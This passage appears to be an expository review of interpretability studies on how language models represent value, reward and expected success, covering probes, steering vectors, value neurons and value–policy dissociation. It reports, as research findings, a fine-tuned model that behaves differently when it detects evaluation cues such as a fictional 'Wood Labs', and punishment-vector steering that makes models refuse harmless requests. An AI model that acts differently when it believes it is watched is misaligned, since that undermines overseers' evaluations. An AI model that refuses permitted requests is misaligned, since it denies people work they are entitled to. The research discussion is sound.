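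The change carried over to other kinds of text. When the researchers put the preferred word into ordinary sentences, its score rose about 25 times as much as other words' scores. They also told the models to use the word in function and variable names when solving programming problems. The solutions became shorter and had fewer comments, as they did under positive steering. Models trained to avoid a word wrote longer solutions with more comments when they had to use it.

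This confidence can have little to do with being right. For example, a model trained to prefer "keyboard" wrote a short program to count certain divisors of a number, given a limit on its prime factors. For a limit of eight, the correct answer is 18, but this program returns 9, and a longer one that the model wrote with the neutral word "harmonica" returns 256.

The preferred word's score rose only in the model's own answers. In the user's prompt, the share of trials in which the preferred word scored highest barely changed, from 19.3% to 20.2%, in ten of the trained models. Steering in the prompt didn't help either. The untrained model chose the word about 38% of the time without steering, and less often with strong steering in either direction.

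The researchers compared these results with those for a second direction, which they call the boundary axis. It contrasts the paragraph after the first +1 with the paragraph in which the player had found the criterion but not yet received positive feedback. Training raised the preferred word's rank along this axis in both the prompt and the answer. Steering along the axis in the prompt also raised the chance of choosing the word, from 37.7% to 44.1%. They conclude that the boundary axis represents how good something is, meaning how likely it is to earn approval, while the value axis represents the model's confidence in its own course.

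This seems right about the value axis, but the results don't make the axis any less like a value function. V(s) evaluates the agent's whole situation, which is the same whichever item on the list the model is reading. V should change only once the model has committed to an answer, which is what happened. A measure of how desirable each option is would be closer to the action value Q(s, a).

The boundary axis may be as good a candidate for representing expected success. In the first of its two paragraphs, the player has an untested guess after a run of failures, and in the second, a guess has just succeeded. The player's expected success might rise from 0.3 to 0.9, a far larger change than at the dash. The paragraphs also differ in other ways, such as whether the conversation contains praise, so this contrast is also imperfect. Still, it is odd that the contrast with the larger change in expected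 success gave the direction that looks more like desirability.

### A maze with neutral symbols

In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) gave language models actual rewards. (A different Han and colleagues extracted the vectors for Schwartz's values.) Rewarding a model for kind answers would teach it about kindness as well as reward, so they wanted a task with no good or bad associations. They built a maze out of emoji and trained several models to move through it in four directions. In one version, reaching a ruler brought a reward, reaching a card index brought a punishment, and a receipt was neutral.

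After the training, they averaged the activations for moves that led to each symbol. With ā for an average, the reward and punishment vectors are

v_reward = ā_ruler − ½(ā_card + ā_receipt)

v_punish = ā_card − ½(ā_ruler + ā_receipt)

The two vectors pointed in almost opposite directions. The formulas partly cause this, because even if the three averages were equally far apart, the vectors would have a cosine of −0.5. A stricter version subtracts only the neutral average from each of the other two, which would give a cosine of +0.5 in that case. The vectors still pointed in opposite directions in this version, so reward and punishment seem to be opposite ends of one axis.

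Han and colleagues then used the vectors on tasks unrelated to mazes. Steering with the punishment vector made models describe themselves more negatively, express more uncertainty, backtrack to a degree that the researchers call pathological, and refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The punishment vector also promoted words about failure and impossibility, and it aligned with directions for negative emotions. The reward vector had the opposite effects.

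They interpret the axis as a representation of functional welfare, meaning how well or badly things are going for a system relative to its goals. "Functional" limits the claim to the representation's role in behaviour, and they do not claim that the models experience anything.

The most important control swapped the symbols, so that the card index brought the reward and the ruler the punishment. The effects stayed with the reward, so they didn't come from a hidden association with rulers. The results also held across model families, sizes and training algorithms, and with or without prior training as an assistant. Updating all of a model's weights gave similar results to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

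The effects also largely persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. This is strange if the axis represents reward, because supervised fine-tuning uses no reward and teaches the model only which moves to make. The axis might instead represent whether the model is doing what its training favoured, which would also fit the rise in value of preferred words in Qwen.

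### Created or recruited

Reinforcement learning could have created a new direction for how things are going, or it could have attached the maze's symbols to a direction that the model already had. Han and colleagues argue for the second explanation, which they call recruitment. A simple model shows what it implies. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the average activations for the ruler, the card index and the receipt before training, and let g be a direction for how well things are going. Suppose training adds k units of g to the activations for the ruler and subtracts k units from those for the card index. The two vectors become

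v_reward = e₁ − ½(e₂ + e₃) + 1.5kg

v_punish = e₂ − ½(e₁ + e₃) − 1.5kg

Before training, k is 0 and the vectors contain only differences between symbols. As k grows, the last term dominates, so the vectors become nearly opposite and swapping the symbols makes little difference. Consistent with this, the vectors that the researchers extracted before the maze training showed little structure apart from a slight relation to emotional valence.

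These equations would look the same if training had created g from nothing, but then there would be no reason to expect a model that hadn't been trained on the maze to respond to g. The researchers therefore used the vectors from the trained models to steer models that had never seen the maze. The effects on sentiment, backtracking, confidence and refusal appeared in those models too, including ones trained only to predict text. This is good evidence for recruitment. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, the conference version of the paper, likewise concludes that the representation already exists in the base model.

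*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) derived a direction from a base model and found that it increased backtracking in a version fine-tuned for reasoning. The direction didn't work just by making words like "wait" more likely, which suggests that it represents something more abstract. *The Pain Axis* found a direction for pain in all 25 of its models. This direction separated painful situations from other unpleasant ones about as well in the 11 base models as in the other 14.

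But a direction may be present in a model before it has all its later effects on behaviour. The valence direction that Berg and Kaiser found in OLMo, for example, hardly affected the model's choices until preference training. This is compatible with the maze results, because the two studies measured different behaviour. A base model's training text is full of people who doubt themselves and complain when things go badly, so the model can learn to continue a failing attempt in that tone. Training on this text is less likely to teach it to choose between meaningless labels based on an earlier state.

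Later training can also change which situations score high. Jiang and colleagues scored 57,432 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, at the last token before the model replied. Among the quarter of prompts with the highest scores, 33% asked the model to extract information from a text, compared with 0% of the lowest quarter. The lowest-scoring prompts included a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake* and questions about whether Taiwan is part of China. The base version of Qwen showed none of these patterns. It seems likely that models learn a general representation of success and failure from text, and that later training determines much of what counts as success for them.

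### Whether either one is a value function

The two constructions have different strengths:

| | Value axis | Functional welfare axis |
|---|---|---|
| Source of feedback | +1 or −1 in a transcript | Rewards and punishments in training |
| Contrast | Tokens after and before the player meets a criterion | Moves to rewarded, punished and neutral symbols |
| Further training of the model | None | Training on the maze |
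| Effect of steering down | More backtracking, less stated confidence, longer code | More backtracking, uncertainty, refusal and negative self-description |
| Evidence from base models | The pattern in user prompts is absent | Steering has similar effects |

Both axes affect confidence and backtracking in the same way, so they may overlap. Extracting both from the same model and measuring their cosine similarity would be an easy test. Neither study shows that its axis is a value function in the strict sense, which would require more than a higher score when the model is doing well.

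A value function should be calibrated. If it assigns 0.7 to a set of half-finished solutions, about 70% of them should succeed. The published results for the value axis mostly show how often one group of texts scores higher than another, which is a weaker property. If three half-finished solutions have a 20%, 50% and 90% chance of success, estimates of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 would rank them perfectly and still be badly wrong. To check calibration, researchers could finish each solution many times, as Chen and colleagues did, and compare its success rate with its projection onto the axis. The axis would also have to predict success better than the average success rate for each problem, a baseline that Chen and colleagues' trained critic barely improved on.

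A value function also depends on the policy, so the same half-finished answer should score higher in a model that is better at finishing it. Consistent with this, when Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on GSM8K, a set of short mathematics problems, the scores of correct answers to new problems of the same kind rose. Scores didn't rise for MATH-500, a different mathematics benchmark. The researchers got similar results with multiple-choice science questions. However, they averaged the score over each whole answer, and a value function should be close to its maximum by the last line of a correct answer, both before and after fine-tuning, because the policy has almost nothing left to do. A rise mainly at the start of the answers would look like a change in expected success, while a uniform rise would look more like familiarity with the format.

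There is some evidence that the functional welfare axis tracks more than confidence or mood. On mathematics questions and a broad test of knowledge, correct answers scored higher along the reward vector and incorrect ones along the punishment vector, even among answers with similar confidence. The axis tracked success in the maze only in models trained on the maze, as expected if success depends on a learned goal. But the axis is also closely linked with emotion, so it is unclear how much of it is general valence. *The Pain Axis* addressed this problem by removing the part of its pain direction shared with fear and other negative emotions, and a substantial part remained. The same procedure would show whether the punishment vector contains anything specific to failing at a goal.

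Expected reward is an even stricter standard because it depends on the size of the reward as well as the chance of getting it. A 90% chance of 1 point is worth 0.9, while a 50% chance of 10 points is worth 5. A confidence direction would rank the first situation higher, but a value function would rank the second higher. Jiang and colleagues define value as the likelihood of success, so their experiments don't distinguish confidence from expected reward. It is also unclear whether the functional welfare axis rises steadily with the total reward of a path through the maze. Its vectors come from moves that lead to a rewarded or punished symbol, so they could represent the immediate reward instead. A value function with a discount factor of 0.9 should also give 0.81 to a position two steps before one worth 1.

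One experiment comes closer to testing learned reward. Jiang and colleagues built a value axis for Nemotron, a model based on Llama, and used it to compare that model with a version other researchers had fine-tuned. The fine-tuning had taught the model to treat mentions of a fictional company, Wood Labs, as a sign of evaluation, and to write type hints during evaluations but not in ordinary use. In the fine-tuned version, prompts that mentioned Wood Labs scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the others, while the original model showed almost no difference. The fine-tuned model may have linked evaluation with reward, or evaluations may simply have had a clearer standard of success. In either case, the axis isn't just a direction for terse code, because higher scores went with more type hints.

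Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly studied one small model, and that their axis may contain features peculiar to the guessing game. Criticism of the functional welfare axis has focused more on its name. Critics of AI welfare research object that researchers can always choose a measure that suits a given system, or alter a system until it satisfies a given measure. Steering a model until it describes itself negatively looks like an example of such alteration. The objection is reasonable against treating the steering results as evidence of welfare, but it is weaker against the finding that correct and incorrect answers score differently, because that finding involves no steering.

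A more practical criticism is that the axis mixes noticing failure with reacting to it. A model that notices an error in a proof should go back and fix it, but it has no good reason to start refusing harmless requests. Training a model so that its activations on failed attempts resemble those on successful ones might get rid of the refusals, but it might also stop the model from noticing its errors.

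## Whether models act on the value they represent

A model could accurately estimate how each available action would turn out and still choose a bad one. Value here means expected success, the second sense of the term, and it can belong to a situation, V(s), or to an action taken in that situation, Q(s, a). Probes can read something like both from language models, and the question is whether the model's next action depends on them.

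### Temporal-difference errors

A reinforcement learner doesn't have to wait for the final outcome to improve its estimates, because it can compare each estimate with the next. The temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The first two terms are the reward just received and the discounted value of the best action in the new state. The last term is the value the agent expected. The agent then adds a fraction of δ to Q(s, a).

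In a two-step game, a player first goes left into an apple room or right into an orange room and gets no reward. The player then goes left or right again and gets a reward. Suppose the player values the first move left at 2 and the best move in the apple room at 10, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. When the player enters the apple room, the temporal-difference error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, so the move was better than expected even though it gave no reward. If the player then makes the best move and gets a reward of 4, the error is 4 − 10 = −6, even though the reward was positive. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two values become 2.7 and 9.4.

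In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B play this game in 100 runs of 30 rounds. The prompt contained the earlier moves and rewards, and the model's weights stayed fixed. The 70-billion-parameter model often learned the best route, while the 8-billion-parameter version did no better than chance. A Q-learning program, which updates its values with the formula above, predicted the larger model's choices better than a program that ignored later rewards.

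The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to break the activations at each of the 80 layers into features. Some features correlated with Q-values and others with temporal-difference errors. The feature that best matched the errors, at layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with them. Setting this feature to zero lowered the model's rewards and made its choices less like Q-learning. Forcing it to a strongly negative value weakened the correlations of later features with both Q-values and errors.

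This is evidence that the model uses the feature, but the control was weak. Demircan and colleagues compared it with the feature that correlated least with the error. If that feature was rarely active, setting it to zero would have done nothing. The features may also track more than reward. Similar ones appeared when Llama was given a random walk through a network of named points, with no rewards, and suppressing one lowered its accuracy at predicting the next point from 24.3% to 18.9%. Temporal-difference learning can also predict which states will come up later, so these features might signal errors in long-range predictions, whether or not those predictions are about anything good.

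### Value neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) found much larger effects in a later study, *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. (They are not the Xu and colleagues who tested probes on ETHICS.) They looked for the value of an unfinished answer, meaning the chance that the model will finish it correctly. Their probe is a small neural network that estimates this value, V, from an activation. They trained it to keep temporal-difference errors small, so that each estimate is close to the next one and the last is close to the final reward of 1 or 0.

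Xu and colleagues then ranked the activation's coordinates by the total size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones. With less than 1% of the coordinates left, the probe predicted success about as well as before. They call the remaining coordinates value neurons. Predictions made before the model starts its answer are only moderately good, though. Averaged over four models and two benchmarks, there was a 67% chance that a random question the model went on to answer correctly scored above a random one it got wrong. With a score based only on the question's length, the chance was 62%.

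To test whether a model depends on these coordinates, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% to zero in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one layer at a time. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers, and to 1.2% in the worst case. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates left accuracy at 74.6%. Zeroing coordinates from a probe trained to predict the next token didn't hurt accuracy either, so not every probe finds coordinates this important.

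Zeroing these coordinates clearly harms the model's performance, but the reason may not be that they represent value. The size of their activations could also explain the harm, since zeroing a coordinate that is usually near 50 changes an activation 100 times as much as zeroing one that is usually near 0.5. Removing coordinates picked by Wanda, a method that takes activation size into account, lowered accuracy to 65.8% on average and to 48.2% in one layer. When Xu and colleagues zeroed four known types of unusually large or influential coordinates in another layer, accuracy stayed between 65.8% and 76.0%, compared with 37.0% for the value neurons. That makes size a less likely explanation, but they still list it as a possible confound, along with whether a probe trained on different answers would pick the same coordinates.

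They also found that zeroing the value neurons in one layer lowered accuracy by 16 to 40 percentage points on three reasoning benchmarks but changed it by less than 4 points on two tests of factual recall. They suggest that the neurons may be specific to reward. Another explanation is that reasoning takes many steps. If zeroing the neurons ruined one step in 100, a 100-step solution would avoid damage only 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% of the time, compared with 99% for a one-step answer.

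A better test would change the value these coordinates represent while keeping the coordinates within their normal range. If the model then abandoned good solutions or continued with bad ones, it would be acting on the value.

Xu and colleagues also trained a probe to predict temporal-difference errors from one paragraph to the next, and used it to choose among four candidate paragraphs at each step of a solution. Accuracy on MATH500, averaged over three models, was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. Activations therefore contain information about which paragraph is better, and ordinary sampling doesn't fully use it.

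### Right probe, wrong action

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a probe identifies the better action when the model picks a worse one. It tests two Qwen2.5 models and GPT-OSS-20B on two tasks. In the first, the model moves through a 5 × 5 grid towards a goal. It observes only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists every cell it has observed so far. The second is WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the reward runs from 0 to 1 depending on how well the purchase matches an instruction. The models did badly at both tasks. The smaller Qwen model reached the goal on 13% of the maps, and on 81% it alternated between the same two moves at some point.

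For the grid, the researchers defined a move's value as minus the number of steps that would remain after it, treating unseen cells as free. A linear probe predicted the values of all four moves from the activation at the end of the prompt. For WebShop, they had the model continue 40 times from each of two or three products it might click and averaged the rewards. A linear probe then compared the activations for two products and predicted which had the higher average. The results, as shares of the decisions they examined, were:

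| Task and model | Probe right | Action right | Probe right, action wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 97.9% | 41.4% | 58.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 99.7% | 62.3% | 37.5% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 98.2% | 64.2% | 34.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3% | 48.7% | 43.9% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 82.3% | 55.2% | 39.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 80.2% | 49.9% | 39.8% |

Luo and colleagues call the pattern in the last column value–policy dissociation. In the grid, this column adds little to the other two because the probe is almost never wrong, so nearly every bad move counts as dissociation.

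The WebShop figures are more informative because the probe makes mistakes there. If the value it reads were driving the models' choices, they should choose the right action more often when the probe is right. They did so 48–52% of the time when the probe was right and 48–72% of the time when it was wrong, so their choices seem to have almost nothing to do with this value.

Some of the wrong choices in WebShop may have been harmless. If the rewards for one product have a standard deviation of 0.4, the difference between two averages of 40 rewards each has a standard error of about 0.09, so one of two similar products could be labeled "better" by chance. But noisy labels would also lower the probe's measured accuracy, which was still above 80%.

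### Why the readout direction did little

Luo and colleagues then tried to make the models act on the value. They first pushed activations along the probe's direction just far enough to change the predicted value by a set amount. This had little effect on the models' preferences at any layer. Larger pushes in the same direction worked at some layers, but with no consistent pattern across tasks.

A direction that works well for measuring value can work poorly for changing it. In the earlier example, value lies along (1, 0) and topic along (0.6, 0.8). A value probe that ignores topic points along (0.8, −0.6), so pushing activations along it changes topic as well as value.

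In Sadeghi and Becker's formula, multiplying the weights of an ideal discriminant by the covariance matrix of the activations gives a multiple of the difference in means. In the example, if value and topic are independent and each has a variance of 1, the covariance matrix has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and multiplying it by (0.8, −0.6) gives (0.8, 0), which points along the value direction. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference in means as the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

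Probes that predict a model's success often fail to improve it when used for steering. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a steering direction for correct answers, including the probe's weights and a difference in means, and none consistently raised success on new questions. The difference in means also failed, which suggests that the geometry isn't the whole problem.

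### Natural Value Transport

Luo and colleagues' second method, Natural Value Transport, learns how activations change when value changes. Each training example i is a comparison with a difference in value Δvᵢ and a difference in activations Δhᵢ. The method finds the matrix B that minimizes

Σᵢ wᵢ|Δhᵢ − BΔvᵢ|² + λ|B|²

Here wᵢ is the weight of a comparison, and λ sets the penalty on large entries in B. To change the value by δv, one adds Bδv to the activation. This regression predicts activations from value, the reverse of what a probe does.

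In WebShop, each Δvᵢ is a single number, and the solution is

B = Σᵢ wᵢΔvᵢΔhᵢ / (Σᵢ wᵢΔvᵢ² + λ)

Suppose three comparisons with equal weights have value differences of 1, 1 and 2, and activation differences of (2, 1), (0, −1) and (2, 0). With λ = 0, B = (6, 0)/6 = (1, 0), which is the right edit for the earlier example. If all the value differences were equal, B would be a multiple of the average activation difference. In WebShop, the method is therefore a difference in means that counts pairs more heavily when their values are further apart.

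The researchers measured how much the log-odds of the higher-value action rose as they strengthened the edit. Natural Value Transport raised the log-odds more consistently than the probe's direction did, mainly in later layers. Random edits of the same length didn't reproduce the pattern, and neither did edits that scrambled the learned relationship, so the effect depended on the edit's direction and not just its length.

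They then combined the two tools, using the probe to pick the better action at each decision and Natural Value Transport to push the model towards it. In the grid, success on 100 new maps rose from 14% to 30% for the smaller Qwen model, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for the larger Qwen model. In WebShop, the average reward rose from .473 to .501 for the smaller Qwen model, from .417 to .458 for GPT-OSS-20B and from .358 to .452 for the larger Qwen model. The last result comes from 454 episodes in which the model had to choose between several products at least once. Steering changed 55% of the decisions that the researchers evaluated.

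Luo and colleagues report random edits for the log-odds but not for success or reward, so it is unclear how much a random edit would change those outcomes. Almost any disturbance might help a model stuck in a loop, although the loop rate in those 454 episodes was only 2% to begin with. The simplest comparison is to take whichever action the probe scores highest, which would show how much of the probe's preference the edits carry into the model's choices. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) uses a probe this way to choose among actions that a robot-control model proposes. Luo and colleagues avoided this method because they wanted to change the model's own choice.

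The grid results could also arise because the edit encodes "up is blocked" instead of "up is worth less". The training pairs compare prompts in which one newly seen cell next to the agent is either blocked or free, and a model that represents a move as blocked will avoid it without evaluating anything. The researchers kept only pairs in which the obstacle also changed the value of some other move, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. WebShop has no such obstacles, so the gains there are better evidence about value.

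The readout direction had little effect here, whereas the preference vector of Gilg and colleagues almost completely controlled Gemma's choices. One likely reason is that Gilg and colleagues fitted their probe to what the model chose, while Luo and colleagues fitted theirs to what would have been best. A direction fitted to choices is more likely to include whatever produces them.

### Who computes the value

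Luo and colleagues conclude that the models compute the value of each action and then fail to use it. But perhaps the models only represent the facts, such as where the obstacles are, and the probe learned to work out the value from them. A statistician who has studied how thousands of similar cases turned out might predict from a doctor's notes which patients will recover, and do so better than the doctor. That wouldn't show that the doctor knew who would recover and ignored it. The probe was likewise trained on data the model never had, either correct distances or the results of 40 continuations per product.

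The model certainly represents the state of the grid. Other linear probes recovered the status of at least 96% of the cells, and got all 25 right in 72–80% of states. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover anything computable from the input. This seriously weakens the evidence for value neurons, because researchers found them with a nonlinear probe.

A linear probe can do less computing of its own than a nonlinear one. For example, suppose the short way to the goal in a ring-shaped corridor is either left or right, and may be blocked. Let g be 1 if the short way is left and 0 if it is right, and let b be 1 if it is blocked and 0 if it is not. Going left is best when g = 1 and b = 0, or when g = 0 and b = 1. For a linear probe's score, xg + yb + z, to be positive when going left is best and negative otherwise, x + z and y + z must be positive, while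 z and x + y + z must be negative. Adding the first two gives x + y + 2z > 0, but adding the last two gives x + y + 2z < 0, so no linear probe can do this. A nonlinear probe can, by computing g + b − 2 max(0, g + b − 1), which is 1 when going left is best and 0 otherwise.

So if a linear probe accounts correctly for detours, the model has probably already combined some of the facts. Luo and colleagues' probe did so in states where the Manhattan distance to the goal (the number of steps if there were no obstacles) was misleading, which is their best evidence that the model computes value. But a network can combine facts without evaluating anything. Activations have thousands of coordinates, many of which mix several facts nonlinearly, and a weighted sum of enough such mixtures can approximate almost any function of the facts.

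A linear probe on a single activation could also estimate the distance to the goal from every cell on the map, including cells that the agent had no immediate reason to evaluate. This finding fits both interpretations. A model that searched backwards from the goal would compute all these distances, but a probe could also derive them from a stored map.

Several controls could help to settle this:

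- **Random labels.** *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a measure called selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy when trained on random labels. This detects probes that memorize, but not probes that calculate, because random labels can't be calculated from the map.
- **The same facts without the model.** One could give a probe the position, the goal and the known cells directly, or the activations of an untrained network. If it ranked moves just as well, the probe on the real model would tell us little. Luo and colleagues' baselines were Manhattan distance in the grid and word overlap with the instruction in WebShop, and neither learns from the correct values.
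- **Reversing the probe.** Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, predict activations from a set of known features, then leave one out and see how much worse the prediction gets. Here, one could predict activations from the map and check whether adding the action values helps. The map features would have to include combinations of facts, or value could help merely by standing in for them.

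Even well-controlled experiments can be inconclusive. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for representations of the routes that a model did not take. Knowing which route the model chose can reveal the others by elimination, so Sion built pairs of worlds in which the choice and the candidate routes stayed the same but a different unchosen route continued. Some other rules in the prompts also differed. A decoder that uses only the unchanged parts must give the same answer in both worlds, so it can be right at most half the time. A probe on the model's activations was right 52.1% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Sion notes that this doesn't show the representations are absent. A positive result wouldn't have shown that the model simulates the other routes either, because the prompts still have to differ somewhere.

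Evidence from what models write avoids the problem because it doesn't rely on a probe. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) had a model work out a score for each action in writing and then act on the scores. The written reasoning was correct 89% of the time, but the model often failed to follow it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples in which GPT-OSS-20B correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction, then moved that way anyway. So models can state relevant information correctly and still not act on it. It is much less certain whether this explains most of the bad moves in Luo and colleagues' grid.

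Okcu and colleagues also found that the gap was smaller after the model had reasoned. They fitted a linear value function to the model's own moves and measured how much value each move lost compared with the best one, given where the model seemed to think it was. The average loss fell from 0.467 when the model had to move immediately to 0.268 after it had reasoned. The first figure is shaky, because before reasoning the fitted values predicted only 29.2% of moves, and guessing among four directions would get 25%. Luo and colleagues read all their activations before any reasoning, used two models with no separate reasoning mode, and set the third to low effort. Some of the dissociation they found may therefore come from models that hadn't yet turned what they knew into a decision. In Okcu and colleagues' experiments, replacing the written reasoning with reasoning from another decision strongly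 redirected the model's next move, while editing activations during the reasoning had limited effects.
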